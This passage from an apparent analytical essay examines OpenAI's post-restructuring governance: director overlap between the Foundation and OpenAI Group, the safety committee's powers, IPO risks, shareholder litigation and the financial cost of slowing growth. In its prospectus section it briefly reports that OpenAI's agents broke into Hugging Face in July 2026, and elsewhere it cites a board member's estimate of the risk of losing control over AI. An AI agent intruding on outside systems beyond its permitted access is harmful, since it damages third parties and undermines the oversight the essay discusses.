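But the reason for slowing down can change the legal standard. If OpenAI grew more slowly because it couldn't protect its models from theft, that would be a security decision, and directors couldn't consider shareholders' interests. Directors therefore have an incentive to call a contested choice a safety decision when they want protection from shareholders, and a business decision when they want to keep the committee out. OpenAI had to give California's attorney general the contract that defines the committee's approval right, but it hasn't published the contract, so the public can't easily check which decisions the right covers.

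### Do the directors have enough independence?

Critics' doubts are mostly about the people who hold these powers. In October 2025, every one of the Foundation's nine directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the boards "virtually identical" and said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two formal delays is at least some evidence that the nonprofit has done so.

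The state agreements gave OpenAI one year to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, serving only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met the deadline when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the year was up. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment satisfied the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. OpenAI had said that an existing Foundation director would switch to serving only on that board. Instead it appointed Christiano, after adding two bank executives to both boards in July. The number of people on both boards therefore rose from eight to nine over the year, while the number serving only on the Foundation's board rose from one to two.

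Christiano's appointment still looks like more than a formality. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that developers should slow down as necessary. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Given his views, he is likely to ask difficult questions about a profitable model, although nine of his ten colleagues on the full board also have duties to OpenAI Group.

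OpenAI defends the overlap by saying it avoids "fragmented governance". This is a reasonable concern, because directors who never attend the company's board meetings may not understand the business well enough to supervise it. The states' answer to the overlap is annual training for everyone who serves on both boards, so that they know which duties apply in each role. OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer helps provide it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission partly makes up for the overlap, because attorneys general can enforce that duty.

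Commercial ties make the problem worse. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten Foundation directors in early September 2026 had business links to OpenAI or its market. Some run companies that are OpenAI customers. California requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's own board decide whether an outside relationship could compromise a director's judgment.

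These criticisms have limited bearing on whether OpenAI can resist its investors, because even a board that always sided with Altman could use Class N stock to ignore angry shareholders. Not For Private Gain similarly noted in 2025 that if the directors were mainly loyal to OpenAI Group, the Foundation's powers would mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover by Musk.

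The overlap does much more damage if Altman, or his successor, is the one who wants the revenue. The Foundation's directors would then have to act against a chief executive they work with at OpenAI Group, over decisions most of them helped make there. Altman's promise to hold firm against investors doesn't cover that situation, which may be the more common one.

### What an IPO could change

The formal powers seem to have stayed the same through most of 2026. As of September, Not For Private Gain reported no amendments to OpenAI Group's certificate since the restructuring and knew of nothing that would have required 21 days' notice.

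The California agreement has no special terms for an IPO. Selling ordinary shares to the public would leave the Foundation's Class N rights and the mission-only rule in place. But companies often adopt a new certificate of incorporation when they list, and OpenAI's investors could then press for changes. Any amendment that materially reduced the Class N rights would require the Foundation's approval and notice to the attorney general. The approval may offer little protection, because people who sit on both boards would be giving it to themselves. The notice is a stronger safeguard because it goes to someone outside the company.

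A narrow new definition of "safety and security" could also weaken the structure, because it would move many decisions back under the balancing duty without changing the mission-only rule. The rule itself is part of the article on public benefit, so OpenAI Group can't amend it without the Foundation's approval, and deleting it would contradict the California agreement. It isn't clear that a new definition would trigger the 21 days' notice, although the Foundation must separately warn California of any material change to the committee's authority.

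Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, which wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the IPO or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. She and Aguilar write that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. A prospectus that explained the mission-only rule and said what "safety and security" covers would largely satisfy both the demand for disclosure and Altman's promise to tell investors that the mission comes first.

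A listing would also affect how easily shareholders could remove directors. New shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary stock, so its opponents would need a smaller proportion of the other shareholders' votes. But in practice they might find a two-thirds majority harder to reach, because many small shareholders never vote.

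## What could shareholders do if OpenAI let the price fall?

Shareholders could sell their shares, vote against directors or sue, but only selling would be easy. The Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors, and Delaware law gives them wide freedom to accept losses for a public purpose. Investors would have a better case if OpenAI had misled them about its priorities than if it had warned them that the mission came first.

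### What an ordinary company owes its shareholders

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend money on employees or good causes, but they need some reason to think shareholders will eventually benefit. Chandler (2010), a Delaware judge, applied that limit to Craigslist, a classified ads website, in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*.

Craigslist ran nearly all its advertisements for free, charging only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Newmark, its founder, and Buckmaster, its chief executive, owned most of the company and liked running it this way. A third shareholder wanted more revenue, and in 2004 he sold his 28.4% stake to the auction site eBay. eBay paid $32 million, half of which went to Newmark and Buckmaster.

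In 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and when it refused, they used their power as directors against it. They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that stopped eBay from buying more shares and made its stake hard to sell in one block. They also issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, and staggered board elections so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself. They defended the pill as a way to protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

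Chandler cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the staggered board stand. He wrote that he admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but he found that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay. He also refused to let them justify it with a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly seeks not to maximize" the company's value for its stockholders, because they had chosen to run a for-profit company and had taken eBay's money.

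If Altman ran an ordinary company, his promise to put the mission before returns whenever they conflict would be risky, because shareholders could present it as an admission of the same kind. His forecast that patient investors will be happy would be much safer. Chandler wrote that courts normally don't question a rational judgment that higher pay or a particular culture will ultimately benefit shareholders. An ordinary board could therefore hold back a dangerous model on the grounds that a disaster would ruin the company, but it would have more trouble defending a sacrifice that it admitted would never benefit shareholders.

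But the ruling didn't require Craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Chandler was reviewing a defensive measure, which Delaware courts examine more strictly than everyday business decisions. He noted that Newmark and Buckmaster could preserve the site's culture as long as they held a majority. Even in an ordinary company, a shareholder can win in court without getting the more profitable strategy it wanted.

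### Who can sue a public benefit corporation?

The balancing duty lets the directors of a PBC accept a loss to shareholders without showing that the public purpose will eventually make money for them. This removes the main legal objection to the policy Newmark and Buckmaster defended. But directors still have to weigh the loss, except on safety and security, where the mission-only rule forbids them from considering it. If OpenAI Group's directors treated "the mission wins" as a fixed rule for prices and advertising too, a shareholder could argue that they weren't balancing anything. Careful directors would avoid this by recording what a decision would cost investors and why they thought it was worth it.

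Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. ChatGPT's users therefore can't sue the directors under the balancing duty for neglecting humanity, even though the mission is to benefit humanity.

Section 367 of the same law also bars most shareholders of a private company from suing. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. An older version, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The current text covers every kind of action, so a small shareholder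 can't avoid the threshold by suing in their own name.

A 2% stake in OpenAI was worth about $17 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and $25 billion at November's valuation of $1.25 trillion. The $11 billion of shares that investors bought in November wouldn't reach 2%, even if combined. Microsoft, which held 27% after the recapitalization, could sue alone, but it has a business relationship with OpenAI to protect.

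After a listing, anyone with $2 million of stock could sue. That is far less than $17 billion, and within reach of a small pension fund or a wealthy individual. The 2% threshold would apply again only if OpenAI Group were worth less than $100 million. However, the shares must be worth at least $2 million on the day of the suit, so a crash would disqualify some of the people it hurt most. Someone whose $3 million of shares had fallen to $1.5 million would need other shareholders to join the suit.

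The lower threshold would also help shareholders who thought OpenAI was neglecting its mission, because directors can fail to balance the mission and shareholders' financial interests by favouring either one too much. A campaign group could buy $2 million of stock and sue over a decision that favoured revenue. For a derivative suit, it would need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so it couldn't wait for a scandal before buying.

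Such a group would have some official evidence. A Delaware PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years, with the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, and facts about the results. The California Attorney General's Office also secured a promise from OpenAI to report publicly at least once a year. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet published the first of these reports, which was due soon.

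### Why a suit would be hard to win

A judge would ask only whether OpenAI Group's directors were informed, had no personal interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve, not whether they had struck the best balance. Growing more slowly to make a product better for its users would easily pass that test, even if most investors hated it.

Shareholders would do better to challenge how the directors reached the decision. If the board gave up $10 billion of revenue without seeing an estimate of the cost, shareholders could argue that it wasn't informed. They could also look for conflicts of interest. Owning OpenAI shares isn't a conflict by itself, but some directors run companies that are OpenAI customers. If one of them voted for a large price cut in the name of the mission, shareholders could point out that the director's own company would save money.

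Shareholders could also argue that nine of OpenAI Group's directors have a conflict of interest, because they owe duties to the Foundation too. That argument would probably work best against deals between the two organisations. In the Craigslist case, Chandler explained that when a director stands on both sides of a transaction, Delaware courts apply their strictest test, which is whether the transaction was entirely fair. OpenAI Group's agreement to supply the Foundation with free staff and technology seems to fit that description better than a decision to delay a model would. But OpenAI accepted that agreement as a condition of its restructuring, and anyone who buys shares in the IPO will have had the chance to learn about it.

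Shareholders might win a suit and still get no money. Delaware lets a company's certificate of incorporation protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal or bad-faith ones. Under section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. If OpenAI Group's certificate gives directors the usual protection, shareholders might get a court order to undo or reconsider a decision, but no compensation for the fall in the price.

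Shareholders who objected to a safety decision would have an even weaker case, because they would first have to convince the court that the decision wasn't about safety or security at all.

### Voting and selling

Dissatisfied shareholders of an ordinary listed company can try to elect new directors who will reverse its strategy. OpenAI Group's shareholders can't, because only the Foundation appoints directors, including replacements for any that shareholders remove. A court is unlikely to see this as unfair in itself. Chandler upheld Craigslist's staggered board partly because Delaware law doesn't entitle minority shareholders to a board seat.

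Shareholders could still sell, which would be far easier after an IPO than it is now. But those who sold after OpenAI announced an expensive decision would get the lower price, so they would avoid only further losses. Some couldn't easily sell. If OpenAI joined a major stock index, funds that track it would have to hold its shares even if their managers disagreed with its priorities, and many people would own a little of OpenAI through their pensions without having chosen to.

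### Warnings in the prospectus

Shareholders wouldn't need $2 million of stock to sue under securities law, but they would have to show that they bought on the basis of false or misleading information. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets IPO buyers sue over materially misleading statements in the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements elsewhere, such as in an interview after the listing, investors usually have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

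A plain warning in the prospectus would therefore protect OpenAI. If OpenAI warned that it might permanently give up revenue for its mission, and that its directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues, people who then bought shares could hardly claim they were misled when it cancelled a profitable model.

Anthropic, which is also a Delaware PBC, has already had to write such warnings. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, less than a month before its shares began trading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down its willingness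 to make real sacrifices for safety.

OpenAI would need to be clear about those costs. An investor can believe that AI might kill everyone and still expect the company to release every model it can sell. That investor could read a warning about extinction without realizing that the directors might choose to make less money.

Warnings can also mislead if they present something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim against Facebook over its warning that others might misuse its users' data, because they alleged that Facebook already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so shareholders could make the same complaint about a prospectus that said only that the company's models might someday attack outside systems.

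Shareholders could also sue OpenAI for failing to put the mission first. For example, the prospectus might stress the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release when managers were already keeping safety problems from the committee. If a model then caused a disaster and the shares crashed, investors could claim that the prospectus had made OpenAI look much more careful than it was. I expect such a suit would be more dangerous to OpenAI than one over a cautious decision, because it would concern facts OpenAI had hidden from investors.

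### When is a promise too vague?

American courts often dismiss claims over statements so general that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Lawyers call such statements puffery, and "We care about safety" is a typical example. "Outside experts test every model before release" is different because it describes a practice, and investors can find out whether it was true.

Hewlett-Packard won a case of this kind in 2017. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had broken the company's code of ethics while the company was promoting it. Shareholders claimed that the promotion had misled them, but the federal appeals court that covers California held that the code expressed aspirations and didn't promise that everyone would follow it.

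Goldman Sachs had more trouble defending a statement much closer to Altman's. The bank had told investors that its clients' interests "always come first", and shareholders sued after the government accused it of misleading clients about a mortgage investment. A judge let the case go ahead in 2012. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic the bank's statements were when deciding whether they had affected its share price. Goldman won in 2023, after more than a decade of litigation, when an appeals court ruled that the shareholders couldn't sue as a class.

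"We are going to put the mission first" would probably count as puffery on its own, because Altman didn't specify anything measurable. His expectation that shareholders will do "super well" is an opinion, and a fall in the share price wouldn't by itself make it false. It could still mislead investors if he didn't believe it, or if he left out facts that seriously undermined it.

His statement to Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case is more specific. If OpenAI wrote in the prospectus that it follows this rule, and then released models without a safety case, investors would have a specific statement to sue over. The same is true of claims about who appoints the directors or what the committee can stop. OpenAI's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the promise vague in the prospectus, even though a specific version would be more useful to investors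 and the public.

### What can executives say before an IPO?

Executives have to be careful about promoting their company around an IPO because buyers are supposed to rely on the prospectus, which describes the company's risks and includes its financial statements. Section 5 of the Securities Act restricts offers to sell shares before a company has publicly filed its registration statement, and it restricts written offers outside the prospectus after that. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long interpreted "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. People call the time when these restrictions apply the "quiet period", although companies can still talk about their ordinary business.

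Google ran into trouble with these rules in 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave Playboy an interview on 22 April, a week before the company filed for its IPO. The magazine published it in August, just as Google was about to take bids for its shares. According to CBS News' *SEC To Ogle Google*, the founders discussed the company's rapid growth and boasted that its search engine had helped save lives.

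Google responded by adding the whole interview to its registration statement as an appendix. *Google to Playboy* (2004), a post on a website for securities lawyers, describes the filing, in which the company also corrected three of the founders' statements and warned that the interview might have violated Section 5. Google denied that it had, but told investors it might have to buy back shares if a court disagreed. Bidding opened the day after the magazine reached some subscribers, and CNN/Money's *SEC won't delay Google IPO* (2004) relayed a report that the regulator would let the sale go ahead.

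MediaPost's *Google Off Hook For Playboy Interview* (January 2005) reported that the SEC would not pursue charges over the interview. The SEC brought a separate Section 5 case against Google over employee stock options, and Google settled it without admitting wrongdoing.

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, cooperated with a New York Times article that appeared on 9 May 2004, while the company was preparing its IPO. CRN's *Google Playboy Article May Raise Concerns* reported that the SEC did make Salesforce delay the offering, which it completed six weeks after the article. Such a "cooling off" period is meant to let the effect of the publicity fade before anyone buys shares.

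The SEC relaxed its rules later in 2005. If an independent publication interviews a company that has publicly filed, the company can usually comply with the rules by filing a copy of the interview within four business days, provided it didn't pay for the coverage.

Dina mentions no regulatory problem with the Vanity Fair interview. When Altman gave it, OpenAI had not published a prospectus or set a price and did not expect to list for months, whereas Playboy's readers could bid for Google shares almost immediately. Altman also volunteered that the price might fall a lot, the kind of risk regulators worry executives will leave out. If he gives a similar interview during the sale, OpenAI may have to file it with the SEC, and investors could then compare his promise with the wording its lawyers had approved.

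## What would a falling share price cost OpenAI and the people who run it?

OpenAI spends far more than it earns, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise new money, though it wouldn't reduce the cash the company already has. In December 2026 OpenAI had enough cash to survive more than a year of slow growth without new investment. Several such years would probably force it to cut spending sharply or accept harsh terms from investors. The Foundation would lose tens of billions of dollars on paper, while Altman, who owns no shares directly, would lose very little.

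### How a low price reaches a company

A company raises money when it sells new shares, but after that investors mostly trade the shares among themselves. A 40% fall in OpenAI's share price would not by itself reduce the company's cash. A profitable company can operate for a long time with a low share price. Meta lost about three-quarters of its market value between September 2021 and November 2022. It laid off 11,000 people, but kept spending billions on virtual reality with money from its advertising business.

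OpenAI isn't profitable, so it will probably have to sell more shares, and a low price would mean selling more of the company to raise the same amount. If OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, its valuation in November, and has a billion shares (a made-up number for simplicity), each share is worth $1,250. To raise $100 billion, OpenAI must sell 80 million new shares, giving the buyers 7.4% of the company. If the price halves to $625 before the sale, OpenAI must sell 160 million shares, and the buyers get 13.8%. Someone who owned 22% before the sale would keep 20.4% at the higher price, but only 19.0% at the lower one. Investors call this shrinking of existing owners' stakes dilution.

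OpenAI has already had a mild version of this problem. Raising the $30 billion it first sought in September would have meant giving up about 2.1% of the company at the $1.4 trillion valuation that Landymore reported, or about 2.4% at $1.25 trillion. By seeking less, OpenAI limited the dilution but will have less money to spend.

A falling share price would also cut employees' pay, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. If the price halved, an engineer who had been promised shares worth $1 million would have $500,000 worth. OpenAI could give the engineer twice as many shares, which would dilute other shareholders, or make up the difference in cash. If it did neither, some employees would leave for Anthropic, whose shares now trade on the stock market.

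Companies also use shares to buy other companies. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io Products, a hardware startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in stock. If OpenAI's shares had been worth half as much, it would have needed twice as many of them, or a seller who believed the price would recover.

A falling share price would also make it harder for OpenAI to borrow, and it plans to use debt markets to pay for its growth. Lenders take some comfort from a high share price because a company in trouble can sell shares to repay them. OpenAI's debt is already expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*.

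Bad news about OpenAI also affects its suppliers, some of which borrow heavily to build data centres. If they find it harder to borrow, they may ask OpenAI to pay sooner. On 4 December, when news spread that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by 12%. Forlini attributes the day's losses partly to trouble at the chipmaker Nvidia.

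A falling share price matters even for safety decisions under the mission-only rule. A director couldn't object that holding back a model would make investors poorer. But the director could still argue, sometimes correctly, that a low share price would drive away the people who make the models safe.

### How much slower could OpenAI grow?

OpenAI's revenue was growing very fast when Altman told Guiducci in September that the company was ready to grow more slowly than it could. Revenue had risen from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts that Garfinkle (2026) described. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion. Quarterly revenue had reached $10 billion by the third quarter.

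At the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini relayed. In October OpenAI had expected to end the year at $70 billion or more, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November.

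OpenAI wanted customers to spend more, and they didn't, so this slowdown isn't the sacrifice that Altman offered to make. If OpenAI attributes the flat revenue to its mission in its prospectus, investors should ask which sales it turned down.

Annualised revenue is also an imperfect measure. Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI combines its income from current subscriptions with a projection, based on recent data, of how much customers will use its products over a year. That projection can be too high or too low. OpenAI responded to the report by pointing to growth in its advertising and new opportunities in cybersecurity. It also told Fortune that annualised revenue from its business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Advertising is still small, with annualised revenue of about $3 billion, or 6% of the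 total, by 虎嗅网's figures. But ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, so people are still willing to pay for OpenAI's products.

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying staff in shares. It spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million in the same quarter on revenue of about $17 billion.

Paying staff in shares uses no cash, so cash burn, a company's cash spending minus its cash income, is a better guide to how long OpenAI can last. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites people familiar with the company's finances, who said it would burn another $40 billion in 2027. The $45 billion for 2026 is about 80% above the earlier forecast, so the 2027 figure may also be too low. A July presentation obtained by the Financial Times forecast that OpenAI would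 burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion, about $100 billion more than OpenAI has, which is why the dilution example used $100 billion.

OpenAI has also promised to buy computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that these commitments came to $1.4 trillion in November 2025, against annual revenue of about $13 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives a newer figure of $750 billion through 2030. The two figures may cover different periods, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI has cut its commitments. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, $750 billion would be almost $190 billion a year.

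OpenAI plans to pay for this by growing. It has told investors that revenue will triple from about $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. The 2026 forecast looks safe even if growth doesn't return this year, because a fourth quarter at the current rate would add about $12.5 billion and bring the year's total to $35 billion. The 2027 forecast is much harder to meet. Starting from today's annualised $50 billion, revenue would have to grow steadily by about 12% a month, reaching an annual rate of around $190 billion by the end of 2027.

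The table shows what would happen to the $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet if the company spent as much as it plans to in 2027, earned less than planned, and raised no new money.

| Revenue in 2027 | Shortfall against the plan | Cash burned | Cash left at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 billion (the plan) | None | $40 billion | $90 billion |
| $70 billion (double the 2026 figure) | $35 billion | $75 billion | $55 billion |
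| $50 billion (no growth from today's rate) | $55 billion | $95 billion | $35 billion |

These calculations are rough and probably overstate the damage, because OpenAI would need less computing power to serve fewer customers. They also depend on OpenAI being able to spend the whole $130 billion.

On these figures, OpenAI could afford to double its revenue in 2027 instead of tripling it, whatever happened to its share price. It could even survive a year without growth, but it would start 2028 with little cash and large computing bills, and its share price would probably have collapsed. It would then badly need investors. OpenAI can therefore afford the slower growth Altman offers for about a year, and after that it depends on whether the company can reduce its commitments.

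A revised deal with Microsoft would help OpenAI withstand a falling share price. In April 2026 OpenAI renegotiated their revenue-sharing agreement to cap its total payments at $38 billion. PitchBook estimates that this will save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion through 2030, and considers the cap the only reason OpenAI could generate cash at all. The same analysts gave OpenAI the lowest score for business quality among companies of similar valuation, so they were not inclined to favor it.

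Of the $50 billion Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI in February, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Delaying the IPO therefore costs OpenAI more than Altman's remarks about feeling no pressure suggest. If OpenAI ran short of cash, it might have to go public at a low share price to collect the $35 billion.

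The cost of putting the mission first also depends on when OpenAI does it. If it decides not to train a dangerous model, it loses the future sales but saves the cost of training. If it trains the model and then holds it back, it loses both the sales and the money it spent on training. Investors could forgive an early decision more easily, since many of them already worry about how much OpenAI spends. To keep Altman's promise at the lowest cost, OpenAI would therefore look for reasons to stop before training begins, but evidence that a model is dangerous often appears only once the model exists.

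### The Foundation owns the same shares

The Foundation is supposed to protect the mission from investors, but it is also one of the largest investors. The 26% it held after the recapitalization would be worth about $222 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. A 40% fall in the share price would remove about $89 billion meant for charitable work.

The Foundation's actual stake is smaller, because OpenAI has sold new shares since the recapitalization. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced most of the funding round that closed in March, put the stake at "over $180 billion". At OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion before the new investment, a 26% stake was worth $190 billion, which is about 22% of $852 billion. A 40% fall would cost the Foundation about $76 billion. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, its stake would be worth about $275 billion, and the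 same fall would cost it $110 billion.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. OpenAI says the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with more shares the further the price is above that level. The recapitalization valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040. In its tax filing for 2025, the Foundation valued its rights to more shares at about $26.8 billion and its existing stake at $140.2 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times's finding, in a report on the filing, that the Foundation had become the country's largest charity by estimated assets.

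Critics can argue that the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI ties the mission to the share price. OpenAI's chairman came close to saying so in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), where he wrote that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds, and that the nonprofit will spend the money on philanthropy. A director who wanted to release a doubtful model could use that reasoning to argue that the release would pay for research into Alzheimer's disease. The mission-only rule should block this argument, because the Foundation is a shareholder too. But the argument would be tempting because the money is for humanity's benefit, and a director could reason this way without saying so.

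Orson Aguilar, one of the leaders of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, has a related worry about who the Foundation's wealth serves. He asked in the Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". If Altman does control the Foundation, it won't resist him whether he wants the share price to rise or lets it fall, so Aguilar's criticism is more about the Foundation's independence than its shares.

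The Foundation can also be seen as an unusually patient owner. It doesn't have to show its own investors a profit each year, and it never needs to sell all its shares. Its warrant depends on the price in 2040, so a crash in 2027 wouldn't cancel it.

The Foundation also spends very little of what it owns. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in medical research, AI resilience (protecting society against the risks of AI) and other programmes, as part of a longer-term commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and AI resilience. After a 40% fall from the March valuation, it would still have about $114 billion, more than four times that commitment. Most of this wealth is shares, so the Foundation might have to sell some to make its grants.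 Raising $25 billion would mean selling about 13% of its stake at the March price, or 22% after the fall. The fall would leave it with less to give away in the end, but it wouldn't have to cancel any announced grants.

The Foundation can easily tolerate the volatility Altman warned about. It would find a permanent fall in the share price harder, because waiting doesn't help if the price never recovers. The warrant also gives the Foundation's directors a mild financial reason to prefer risky bets to safe ones. It pays nothing if the share price rises ninefold and a great deal if it rises twentyfold, and the Foundation owes nothing if the price collapses. But the warrant is worth much less than the shares, so this shouldn't dominate their decisions.

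An IPO would give the Foundation a way to reduce the conflict. It could gradually sell its ordinary shares and put the money into other investments without losing its Class N powers. Its grants would then depend less on OpenAI's share price. Large sales could push the price down, and the Foundation would miss any later gains on the shares it sold. But if it had $100 billion in other investments, its directors could vote to cancel a profitable model without also cutting the charity's budget.

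### Who else would lose money

When the recapitalization closed, current and former employees and other investors held the 47% of OpenAI Group not owned by the Foundation or Microsoft. OpenAI hasn't broken down that share on its structure page. A more detailed list of shareholders circulated online in spring 2026, but The VC Corner's *OpenAI's Cap Table Just Leaked. Here's What's Actually Inside* (2026) reported that it was labelled an estimate and "not an official disclosure".

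Readers have reason to distrust such lists. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page with such figures, puts Microsoft's stake at 26.79% after that round. Microsoft held almost exactly that much before the round, and the new shares should have reduced its stake to about 23%. The page's figure of 11.73% for SoftBank is also a guess, though a more plausible one, since SoftBank has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI.

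The next table shows what a 40% fall from the March valuation would cost some of the main holders. The figures for Microsoft and the Foundation assume that neither has bought or sold shares since the recapitalization, and the figure for SoftBank relies on the anonymous page.

| Holder | Approximate value at $852 billion | Loss from a 40% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $197 billion | $79 billion |
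| OpenAI Foundation | $190 billion | $76 billion |
| SoftBank | $100 billion | $40 billion |
| Greg Brockman | Nearly $30 billion | Nearly $12 billion |
| Sam Altman | A small indirect interest | Very little |

Some of OpenAI's largest investors are also its suppliers, so they would have a second reason to object if it slowed down. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI uses, and Microsoft and Amazon sell it computing power. If OpenAI trained fewer models, these companies would lose sales as well as money on their OpenAI shares. They can't replace OpenAI Group's directors, but OpenAI depends on them, so they can negotiate hard over prices and delivery dates.

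Brockman disclosed his stake in May 2026 while testifying in Musk's lawsuit. He said he hadn't invested any of his own money in the company, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he hadn't given most of the stake to the Foundation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Molo also questioned him about a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

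A nine-year-old note doesn't show what Brockman would do about a dangerous model in 2027. He could lose $12 billion and still have about $18 billion, so a loss that size needn't change how he lives. But Altman would need Brockman's support for an expensive decision, and Brockman has billions of dollars at stake in the result.

Ordinary employees may feel a fall more than Brockman would. An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $800,000 if the price fell 40%, and may have been counting on that money to buy a house. Staff also have more power than most small shareholders, because OpenAI can't easily replace its best researchers. If many of them threatened to leave over a cancelled product, Altman might find them harder to ignore than any investor.

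Less is known about the directors, though OpenAI stated on its website in 2023 that its independent directors held no equity. American law will require the prospectus to list how many shares each director and top executive owns, so buyers will be able to see which of the people deciding on the mission would lose money if the share price fell.

### Altman has no shares of his own

Altman confirmed to Guiducci that he owns no OpenAI shares directly. He has what he called a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investment company he used to run. His salary is $76,001, according to *Leaked Cap Table*.

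Altman told a Senate committee under oath in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. He didn't mention the Y Combinator interest, which OpenAI disclosed on its website that year. His answer was arguably incomplete, but the omission doesn't matter much if the interest is as small as he says. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he testified again in May 2026, in the trial where Musk accused him and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission to get rich. That accusation is harder to make against Altman, who has no shares, than against Brockman, who has nearly $30 billion worth.

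Yet Altman told Guiducci that owning no shares had been a mistake and that he wishes he had taken the stock. Money was once a strong motive for him, he explained, and he still enjoys luxuries, but he doesn't want any more "stuff". Most people don't think that way, he said, and having no equity had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing".

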